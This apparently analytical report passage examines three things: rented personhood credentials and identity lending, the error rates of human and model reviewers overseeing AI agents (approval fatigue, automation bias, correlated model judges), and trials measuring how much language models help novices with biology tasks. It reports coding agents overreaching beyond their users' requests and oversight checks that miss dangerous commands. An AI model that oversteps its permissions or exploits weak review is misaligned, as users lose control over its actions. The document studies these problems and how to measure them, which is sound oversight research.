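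The admissions are good evidence that many recruits were paid workers. The silence is weaker evidence, because people who were content with a little extra money wouldn't complain either. The paper reports conversations with operators but no survey of the people they recruited.

How much the recruits understood hardly matters to the ticket seller, because a well-informed student who lends an account for $10 helps the reseller as much as someone who thinks it is a game. Their understanding does matter a great deal for deciding whom to blame and for predicting whether a warning would help.

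### What 500 people would cost

Around the time of the crisis, an Idena account earned about $2 to $14 a round for perhaps half an hour's work. If the reseller had to pay each person that much, 500 ticket accounts would cost $1,000 to $7,000. The reseller expects to make $40,000 on the tickets, so the expense would be noticeable but wouldn't deter them.

The comparison is rough. Nobody knows what the operators paid, and the price could be too high or too low. The $2 to $14 is what an account earned, and an operator would normally pay less than that. Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median hourly wage at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, two countries where they had confirmed large pools. At those rates, paying 500 people for half an hour would cost about $180 in Indonesia or $545 in Russia.

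But Idena's recruits had little to lose. Someone whose credential also opens their bank account or dating profile might want far more than $14 to hand it over. A seller that required a local payment card would also force the reseller to recruit in a richer country. And the reseller needs all 500 people for one sale, while an Idena operator could build up a pool over months.

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* gives guesses at the price of an account in other systems. These are about $30 for Proof of Humanity, which used a video and a deposit, and $50 for BrightID, which used video meetings. At these prices, the reseller would pay $15,000 or $25,000 and still make money.

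The same analysis describes a problem that gets worse as more services accept the credential. If recruiting each person costs the same, the cost of n extra accounts, C(n), depends only on n. Their value, V(n), rises with each new service because the same accounts can be used for more things. A limit that is safe while the credential only protects a forum may stop being safe when it also protects ticket sales and votes, even if the check has not changed.

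### The trade in World IDs

World has had trouble of this kind too, but some of the reports are much better than others.

In May 2023, before World's currency launched, a Chinese news site reported that people in China were buying iris scans from Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* noted that the site hadn't made clear whether the scans were genuine or had worked. In a statement to The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023), World confirmed part of the story, acknowledging "a few hundred instances" in which somebody had paid people to sign up and the ID had gone to a third party's app. That was a tiny share of its 1.7 million sign-ups at the time, but it includes only the cases the company noticed.

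The most detailed account is DL News' *Worldcoin’s eyeball-scanning stations were gamed by hustlers who exploited the homeless*, which reports that in spring 2024, groups at scanning sites in Berlin gave refugees and homeless people a cheap phone and promised them up to €50 for a scan. The recruits then gave back the phone, along with the ID and roughly $100 in cryptocurrency. DL News estimated that one group may have collected 95,000 tokens, worth about $685,000, in two months. At 13 tokens per sign-up, that would be about 7,300 people.

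This estimate relies on one person's judgement that the group accounted for half of the suspicious scans, so the true number could be much lower. The hustlers wanted the tokens, and nothing in the report shows that they used the IDs for anything else. Still, they recruited people in a rich country for €50 or less, even though staff questioned applicants and turned some away. But the staff weren't neutral. DL News reported separately that outside companies ran the sites and earned tokens for each scan.

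The lowest price is the least reliable. *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT accused World of having created a black market in verified accounts. Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics* adds that a screenshot showed accounts on sale for as little as $0.50. An advertisement doesn't prove that an account exists or works. Even if the price is genuine, it could mean that World IDs are very easy to get, or that they are nearly worthless to buyers because they can't pass World's later face checks.

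DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a wider trade, beyond World IDs, in which people create accounts in bulk and sell "aged" ones or ones that have already passed an identity check.

### Borrowed identities in remote work

Employers check far more than websites do, but people have lent their identities to get past those checks too. In November 2025, the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas from three Americans who had let overseas IT workers use their identities to get jobs at US companies, part of a series of cases about schemes that earn money for North Korea. The three kept the companies' laptops at home and installed software that let the workers control them from abroad. Two of the three also appeared for drug tests in the workers' place.

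This is an almost pure case of puppeteering. The identity was real, the laptop was in the right country, and a real person appeared when the employer asked for one, but somebody else did the job. The companies paid about $1.28 million in salaries. One of the three, who was serving in the US Army at the time, received at least $51,397, and the others at least $3,450 and $4,500. Together that is only about 5% of the salaries, but the lenders still cost thousands of times more than an Idena recruit did for one round.

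Many such schemes use stolen identities instead. In July 2025, according to the same department, a court sentenced an Arizona woman to 102 months in prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at 309 US businesses using the stolen identities of 68 Americans. The victims didn't know that anyone was working under their names. An employer that only sees a valid Social Security number can't tell whether the identity was stolen or willingly lent, but the two cases need different remedies.

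### Theft

Repeated face checks work well against credential theft, because the owner wants the credential back and the thief doesn't have the owner's face. Haig, in *Worldcoin Pilots ‘Face Auth’ Account Verification To Prevent Fraud*, describes World's version, which started as a pilot in September 2024. The app compares the user's selfie with the picture from the original scan. World acknowledges in its white paper, quoted by Ohlhaver and colleagues, that the user's phone isn't fully trustworthy, so a thief who controls the phone might submit a fake image. That is much harder than copying a document. Torpey (2026), in *Identity Verification Is Broken*, reports that a criminal service is offering more than 153 million scans of US and Canadian driver's licences, apparently from an identity verification company.

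Revocation also helps. WorldDAO describes a reset that lets a victim return to an Orb, get a new World ID and deactivate the old one. This partly addresses National Defense University's objection that people can't replace an iris, because only the credential has to change. But the victim has to notice the theft first, and a system that hides where people use their credentials may also hide the thief's activity from the victim.

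A stake makes theft worse. In Idena, anyone with the key could withdraw the stake, so a larger stake was also a larger prize.

### Coercion

A person whose husband or employer demands the use of their account will usually pass any face check, because they are physically present. Ohlhaver and colleagues call revocation and re-registration key defences against coercion, citing Buterin (2023), *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*. That seems right when the coercer takes control once and leaves, but less convincing when the coercer lives with the victim, since revocation is useful only after the victim gets away. The nearest Orb may also be in another city.

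A more promising approach gives the victim something harmless to hand over. Merino and Ford (2025), in *Coercion-Resistant E-voting and Proof of Personhood*, describe an election system in which each voter enters a booth alone and a kiosk prints a real credential and as many fake ones as the voter wants. Real and fake credentials look alike and both appear to work, but the count leaves out every vote cast with a fake.

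The voter can tell the real credential from a fake by the order in which the kiosk prints its codes. The kiosk uses a type of interactive proof that is convincing only if the prover commits to a number before learning the verifier's challenge. It commits first for the real credential, but for a fake it gets the challenge first and makes up a proof to fit. The finished papers look the same, so the voter can't later prove to anyone else which one is real.

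In a user study, 96% of participants understood what the fake credentials were for and 76% made at least one, but only 53% said they would do so in real life. The rest would have only their real credential to hand over.

The method also works only if nobody can see the effect of a single vote. A coercer who wants concert tickets will know within minutes whether the credential was fake, because the tickets don't arrive. The same goes for salaries and cryptocurrency. Fake credentials therefore work well for voting but probably poorly for most other uses.

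### Willing lending

Someone who lends an account for money has a reason to cooperate with the reseller, at least until they are paid, so face checks only make the lender appear more often. Idena required participants to appear every one to three weeks, and operators still gathered hundreds of people at the same moment, round after round. The checks must be frequent to have much effect. With World's badge for video calls, which Torpey describes, a person who lends an identity to a remote worker would have to appear about 250 times a year under the 24-hour default, but only about 12 times under the 30-day maximum.

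A check at the moment of purchase would be harder on the reseller, who would need 500 people with their phones ready when a popular concert goes on sale. It would annoy fans just as much, and would block any fan whose program buys tickets at three in the morning.

New features may also make it easier to lend a World ID. Salmon (2026), in *World launches upgraded ID for apps, AI & business*, and Coinlive report that one World ID can now have several keys, which people can replace or revoke. This helps people who own both a phone and a laptop, but a lender could presumably also add the reseller's device, keep using the ID, and remove the device when the job is done. This would be harder if the service also asked for a selfie.

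Revocation can make lenders less reliable. WorldDAO expects people to be less willing to buy an ID if the seller can get a new one and switch off the old. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* proposes going further by letting the lender reclaim the account together with a deposit that the operator has paid. If a fraction r of lenders do this and the deposit is D, each account that the operator manages to keep costs an extra

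D × r / (1 − r).

With a deposit of $150, this adds $37.50 per account if a fifth of the lenders reclaim their accounts, and $150 if half do. The higher figure would be enough to ruin the reseller, since 500 accounts would cost an extra $75,000. In Idena, though, reclaiming was rare, partly because many recruits didn't know they could do it. A lender who already had an account with their own deposit would also have none of the reseller's money to take. And without a deposit, revoking an account after the sale doesn't help, because the reseller already has the tickets.

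Stakes work against selling for the same reason, but Idena's experience suggests that people who can't safely buy an account will rent its owner. Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that a black market in accounts may be a sign of weak defences, and that puppeteering follows when defences improve. Stakes can deter renting only if someone can prove it happened and take the stake away. Bounties for exposing operators might achieve this. A large stake would also keep out honest people who can't afford one.

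Idena had more success when it reduced what a pool could gain. Under its rules, each pool had one vote, however many accounts it contained. In May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts held 61% of accounts but about 2.4% of votes, while people outside pools held 27% of accounts and about 89% of votes. The people outside pools were therefore able to change the rules before pool operators could take over. But the operators had declared their pools, because doing so saved them money and they cared more about rewards than votes. A ticket reseller, by contrast, would gain nothing by declaring 500 accounts as a single pool.

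### Whether lending still costs enough

Defenders of personhood credentials can accept all this and reply that even a credential people can lend makes it more expensive to act at scale. Idena's check forced operators to find, pay and organise thousands of people, any of whom could talk to a journalist or run off with the stake. Without the check, one program could have opened thousands of accounts overnight.

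This is true, and it may be enough against spam or fake reviews. But a higher cost protects a service only if it exceeds what an account is worth. In Idena, the check made attacks more expensive, though the accounts earned enough to pay the people who verified them. The reseller is in a similar position, since each account is worth $80 and hiring a person might cost $14.

To estimate how many verified people don't control their accounts, an issuer could pick accounts at random and invite their holders to a meeting at short notice. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests having people sign a random code while their phone is in airplane mode, which would show that the phone isn't passing requests to an operator somewhere else. An operator might still keep a copy of the key, so the issuer should also ask holders in confidence whether anyone pays them. The share who failed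 the test or didn't come would give an upper estimate, since some honest holders would miss the meeting too.

It would also help to know how the price per person changes with the number of people recruited. The argument that C(n) grows in proportion to n assumes that the 5,000th recruit costs no more than the first. If an operator runs out of willing acquaintances after 200 people, a limit on each person is much stronger than Idena suggests. The Indonesian operator reached more than 1,400 accounts within a year, so the number of available recruits in a poor country is probably higher than that. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the cities where most expensive concerts take place.

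## Whether a human reviewer catches a machine's errors

Someone who fully controls an account may still approve whatever their software suggests. Requiring a person's approval reduces mistakes only if the person notices them and doesn't block too many correct suggestions.

Suppose a machine errs with probability e. A reviewer catches and corrects a share c of its errors, and wrongly overturns a share f of its correct outputs. The final error rate is then

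e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

The first term covers the errors the reviewer missed, and the second covers the errors the reviewer introduced. If e = 0.05, c = 0.5 and f = 0.04, the terms are 2.5% and 3.8%, for a total error rate of 6.3%. That is worse than the machine's 5% without review, even though the reviewer catches half of all errors and leaves 96% of the good work alone.

Suppose a machine errs at rate e, and a reviewer overturns its wrong outputs with probability c and its correct outputs with probability f. Review lowers the error rate only if c/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. The reviewer therefore has to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one when the machine errs 5% of the time, and more than 99 times as likely when it errs 1% of the time. As the machine improves, a reviewer who used to lower the error rate can start to raise it, even if the reviewer's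 accuracy hasn't changed.

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is often wrong for approvals. Alice has to ask again if she refuses a purchase that her agent got right, but she may lose her money if she accepts one that it got wrong. In the example, review prevents 2.5 wrong approvals per 100 cases and adds 3.8 wrong refusals. Ignoring the reviewer's time, review is still worthwhile if a wrong approval does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a wrong refusal, which is easily true when a bank reviews large transfers.

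*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides values for both c and f. In its experiment, people without a software background supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on every action separately blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and 5.9% of the required ones. Review therefore cut the share of wrong outcomes from 39% to 19%.

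But few people would keep an agent that oversteps 39% of the time. With the same c and f, review would increase the number of wrong outcomes if fewer than 9% of the agent's actions were overreach. However, c may be a little too low, because a call to the airport to confirm a flight counted as overreach. Many users would welcome that call, and 30 of the 34 participants approved it.

### People and machines deciding together

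*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to what a reviewer does. On average, the combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

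The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, beating people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

One experiment in the collection shows both patterns, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. People working alone were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews and 81% of the time when identifying birds. With the AI, they were right 69% and 90% of the time, respectively. Adding people to the AI raised the error rate from 27% to 31% for hotel reviews and cut it from 27% to 10% for birds, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes about birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

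Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later review by the same researchers, uses AI agents to find and read experiments with generative AI. As of October 2026, it had covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection. As in that collection, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, here by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments test the AI alone.

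Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The difference may have other causes, since the comparison is between different experiments. Still, it suggests giving reviewers their own question to answer instead of asking them to grade the machine's answer.

### Laws that rely on a reviewer

Many laws assume that human oversight works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 policy documents and found that 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the EU's data protection law does. An organisation can get around such a rule by employing someone to approve everything. Another 14 stress that officials can choose to override an algorithm. The remaining seven, including the proposal that became the AI Act, call for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it.

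Green argues that letting people override algorithms seldom helps because they do so in the wrong cases. Police in London judged computer-generated face matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often rejected an algorithm's advice to release a defendant, which led to more people being jailed before trial. Much of this evidence concerns simple scoring tools, so it is a poor guide to how people review current models' output. Green's other objection, which doesn't depend on the technology, is that agencies feel safe adopting a flawed system if everyone believes a reviewer will catch its errors, and the vendor can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

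### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too much, lowers c. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a well-known demonstration, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. However, the researchers had simulated the product, and radiologists would probably stop trusting a real one that was wrong so often.

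Newer experiments with real models have had more favourable results overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing a model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

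When the model was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, the physician usually held firm if none of the model's sources seemed to support it. This happened in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support the wrong answer, the physician held firm in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and a more plausible mistake may also be easier to find support for. But requiring a model to cite sources is a common remedy for automation bias, and here physicians showed more of that bias when the sources seemed to support the model.

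The model alone correctly answered about 88% of the 192 questions for which three physicians rated its sources, so the physicians would probably have scored higher by always accepting its answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar result from a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which clinicians diagnosed better with AI assistance than with conventional resources but didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

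Pathologists have had mixed results. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed their answer to match the AI 67 times, 29 times correctly and 38 incorrectly. Time pressure didn't make the incorrect changes more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. By contrast, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that adopting wrong AI advice caused harm in only 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total. However, c can't be calculated from this figure because the total includes all the cases in which the advice was right, so the pathologists may have resisted nearly all the bad advice or received very little of it.

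People also reject correct advice, which raises f. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Training people to be more suspicious of machines could therefore make their decisions worse.

In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that participants accepted more wrong suggestions if they had to correct the errors they flagged. An employer that requires a written reason for refusing a suggestion but not for approving one may likewise encourage reviewers to let errors through, because refusing takes more effort. In the same experiment, participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than any demographic factor.

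### Reviewers who ask a model

The reviewer may also be a hybrid. If a loan officer asks the same model that assessed an application whether the assessment is right, the model will often repeat its mistake. In the extreme case, the model always confirms its assessment and the officer always accepts the answer, so c and f are both zero and the final error rate is e. In the earlier example e is 5%, which is better than the 6.3% with an independent reviewer. But the bank is paying for a review that changes nothing, and its records suggest that a person checked the decision.

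Using a different model helps less than one might expect. Suppose two models each err on a share e of yes-or-no questions, and their errors have correlation ρ. If the reviewer looks into every disagreement and always settles it correctly, then

c = (1 − e)(1 − ρ).

When both models agree on a wrong answer, the reviewer has no reason to look. If each model's error rate (e) is 0.05, the reviewer catches 95% of errors when the models err independently, 75% when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.21, and 19% when it is 0.8. As *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, you can't tell from agreement alone whether both models are right or both are making the same mistake.

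*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 among ten models acting as judges, and calculates that the ten together provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for n equally correlated judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation, gives the same answer. It also implies that any number of such judges would provide less information than five independent ones.

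*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If this continues, better models will make fewer errors, but a second model checking their work will miss a larger share of those that remain.

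It is uncertain how often paid reviewers consult a model, but there are good data on crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and writing style that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. However, summarising is an especially tempting task to hand to a model. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on a crowdsourcing platform said they had used models to answer open-ended survey questions.

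*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) measured ChatGPT use directly by matching the chat histories of 408 workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, to 712,930 submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it had contributed to only 1% of submissions, and this share didn't rise over more than three years. The true share of AI-assisted submissions could be higher, because about three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services, which the researchers couldn't see. But everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably pushes the estimate up.

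The low average is less reassuring for an organisation with a handful of reviewers than for someone who collects answers from thousands of people, because 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. If one of those workers is on the team, a large share of the team's reviews may come from a model. The organisation might not notice. Researchers on Prolific paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions clearly prohibiting AI.

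### Approval fatigue

Coding agents, which write software and run commands, are a good place to study the "prompt fatigue" that South and colleagues warn about, because they may ask for permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many do so without really looking.

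The approval rate alone can't show whether a reviewer catches errors. If 3% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 97%, and so does someone who refuses 3% of requests at random. Most commands are routine, and a developer who has seen the agent run the same tests 50 times has good reason to approve them again.

Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. They can evidently refuse, but people dislike plans for many reasons unrelated to danger. Experienced users may also supervise in other ways. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the share of sessions in which users approve everything automatically rises with experience from about 20% to over 40%, but users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns instead of 5%.

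Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six that the checker missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

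Anthropic was making the case for its checker, and the testers weren't risking their own code or data. Real developers are probably more careful, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half. The comparison between the testers and the checker is less certain. The dangerous commands were planted, so the experiment can't show whether a checker from the agent's own developer would overlook the kinds of mistakes the agent tends to make. The published results also omit how often the testers or the checker refused harmless commands.

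Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Having heard of security or privacy problems with agents didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after adjusting for how much people used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear about and how often they approve actions without close review.

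Permission systems can make fatigue worse by learning from approvals that users gave when tired. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may have been tired.

Even an attentive reviewer would miss some errors, because the approval prompt doesn't show what the code will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The prompt shows a short, ordinary-looking command, but approving it lets the script run whatever code it contains.

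### When review works

Defenders of human review can reply that it works when the reviewer has separate information, few decisions to make, and real power to refuse. They can add that many of these reviewers did not work under those conditions.

The most important factor is probably whether the reviewer has information that the machine didn't use. If Alice's agent buys tickets for the wrong night, she can spot the mistake because she knows when she is free, even if the agent is far better than she is at comparing prices and seats. A loan officer who sees only the data that the model has already used must be better than the model at interpreting it, which is much harder. The survey by Wu and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, since developers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made were less likely to approve some of the riskiest actions, such as running destructive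 commands or reading secrets.

Giving reviewers fewer decisions should reduce their fatigue. An agent can be allowed to act freely inside a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do little damage, and ask for approval only before leaving it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), this cut the number of approval prompts in Anthropic's coding agent by 84%.

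But fewer prompts don't guarantee better answers. The testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. In Yan's experiment, one group decided on every action as it came up, while another set rules in advance to allow, forbid or be asked about categories such as spending money. The group with rules received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the overreach it was asked about, compared with 40% in the other group. Some of the difference may arise because people who had forbidden a category never saw its prompts. But the group with rules also blocked less overreach overall, mainly because its members chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved the requests.

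A reviewer who can't refuse an output has a c of zero, no matter what they notice. But the power to refuse helps only if the reviewer has some way to tell good outputs from bad ones. The American judges had that power and often used it badly.

A designer can use the reviewer's separate information by asking for it before showing the machine's answer. Instead of asking Alice to approve two seats for June 4, the app could ask her which date she wants and compare her reply with the basket. She can't answer that question by clicking "yes" out of habit. This works for facts that Alice knows, but not for a diagnosis. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also gave their own answers first, and still abandoned some correct ones when the model disagreed.

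### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

An organisation can measure c with a seeded-error test. It mixes cases with known errors into the reviewer's normal work, without revealing which they are, and counts how many the reviewer catches. Estimating a c of about 50% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 96 planted errors. If a reviewer handles 300 cases a day and 2% of them contain planted errors, the test would take 16 working days.

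The test also needs cases known to be correct, because otherwise a reviewer who refuses everything would get a perfect score. Measuring a false-refusal rate f of 4% to within one percentage point takes about 1,500 correct cases. The reviewer handles that many in a week, but somebody has to establish that each one was correct.

A planted error must not take effect even if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic changed only the text of the prompt, so no dangerous command could run. A hospital that planted a false report would have to intercept it before it reached a doctor.

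The planted errors should also resemble the machine's own, and the safest source is its past mistakes. Invented errors may be too obvious, or they may be easy for a model to spot, which would make a reviewer who relies on a model look better than they are. Planted errors should also be rare, because people probably look harder when they keep finding mistakes. In the mammography study, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and in Yan's simulation 39% of the actions were overreach, so neither shows how people behave when they find an error once a month.

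The test works equally well when the reviewer is a hybrid. The organisation doesn't need to know whether the loan officer asked a model, because c measures how well the officer and any model perform together. It has to repeat the test when the bank's model changes or reviewers start using a new one, because either change may alter the overlap between the reviewers' errors and those of the bank's model.

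The ticket seller can't run this test on Alice, because she approves purchases in another company's app. Only that company can plant errors there, so the seller would have to ask it for the results.

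## How much a model adds to an attacker's abilities

An attacker who takes a model's advice has to notice when it is wrong. If a plan has 20 steps and the model gets one badly wrong, the plan may be worthless to an attacker who can't tell which one. How much a model adds therefore depends on who is using it and on whether mistakes show up early enough to fix.

Most of the controlled evidence comes from biology studies in which people did harmless laboratory tasks, answered test questions, or wrote plans that nobody carried out.

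### The first studies

In early 2024, OpenAI and the research institute RAND each published a study of whether models helped people plan a biological attack. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and compared those given GPT-4 and the internet with those given only the internet. On a ten-point scale, the model group's answers were more accurate by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 points among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. RAND had people write attack plans and found no significant difference between plans written with and without a model. One of its two models slightly raised the scores, and the other slightly lowered them. RAND's participants also had trouble with the models refusing their requests, while OpenAI used a research version of GPT-4 that refused less.

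Both studies tested models from 2023, so they are poor evidence about current ones. In Anthropic's later planning trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan, and one group had Claude as well as the internet. Claude helped somewhat, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier trials had as few as 8 to 10 participants. Even so, Anthropic's results contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

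### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and coding tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. People in the model group could use several leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare the models' answers.

Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, a roughly three-and-a-half-fold increase. The headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds, not of accuracies. The effect is large, but novices with models still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong.

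Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. On a set of practical virology questions, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices with only the internet. Experts did better in molecular biology, scoring 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with models. The best model alone scored 49.2% on that test, nearly twice the novices' score, so the novices fell well short of what the models could do.

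There were two exceptions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. On a long virology task, the model group did slightly worse than the internet group, 53.4% against 58.2%. Both groups had received the scientific paper the task was based on. A model may help a novice largely by finding the right source, which doesn't help much if the novice already has it.

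Participants with models were also more confident. When they said they were certain, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the internet group. Models therefore improved people's judgement of their own answers, but an attacker who acted only when certain would still be wrong more often than right.

About 90% of the model group gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. This is worrying, though weaker evidence than a count of refusals would be. Some participants also had experience testing models, so the result may not apply to everyone who might try.

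### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of the 153 participants, 77 could use models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The tasks stood in for the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

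Four people with models did so (5.2%), and five without (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

Models made more difference at the intermediate steps. The model group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

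Combining all five tasks in the trial gives an estimated 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues added this analysis afterwards because few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. It is probably still the best single estimate of how much mid-2025 models helped novices in a laboratory.

Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish. Because completion rates were low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

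The December 2025 pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues was much too small to settle how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried a common, harmless three-day procedure. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it finished. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three.

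In preparatory sessions for the pilot, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that received video of them from a camera, and its instructions often included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed not to have this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Models | Outcome | Internet only | With models |
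|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Mid-2025 | Correct answers at a computer | About 5% | Over 17% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Mid-2025 | Finished three laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | OpenAI's o1 | Finished one laboratory task in two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The two larger studies used largely the same models, so the models' age can't explain the difference between their results. Part of the difference is uncertainty. Converted to a ratio of success rates, the interval from Zhang and colleagues runs from roughly 2.4 to 5.3, which slightly overlaps with the laboratory trial's 0.24 to 2.62. But the best estimates are far enough apart that the tasks probably matter too.

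The usual explanation is tacit skill, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. A model can describe how healthy cells look, but a beginner still has to recognise them. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which fits this explanation.

It doesn't fit all the results, though. More than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be a good example of a task that requires tacit skill. The model group fell short on only one of the 22 steps, which was finishing a different task that began with planning people could do entirely on a computer.

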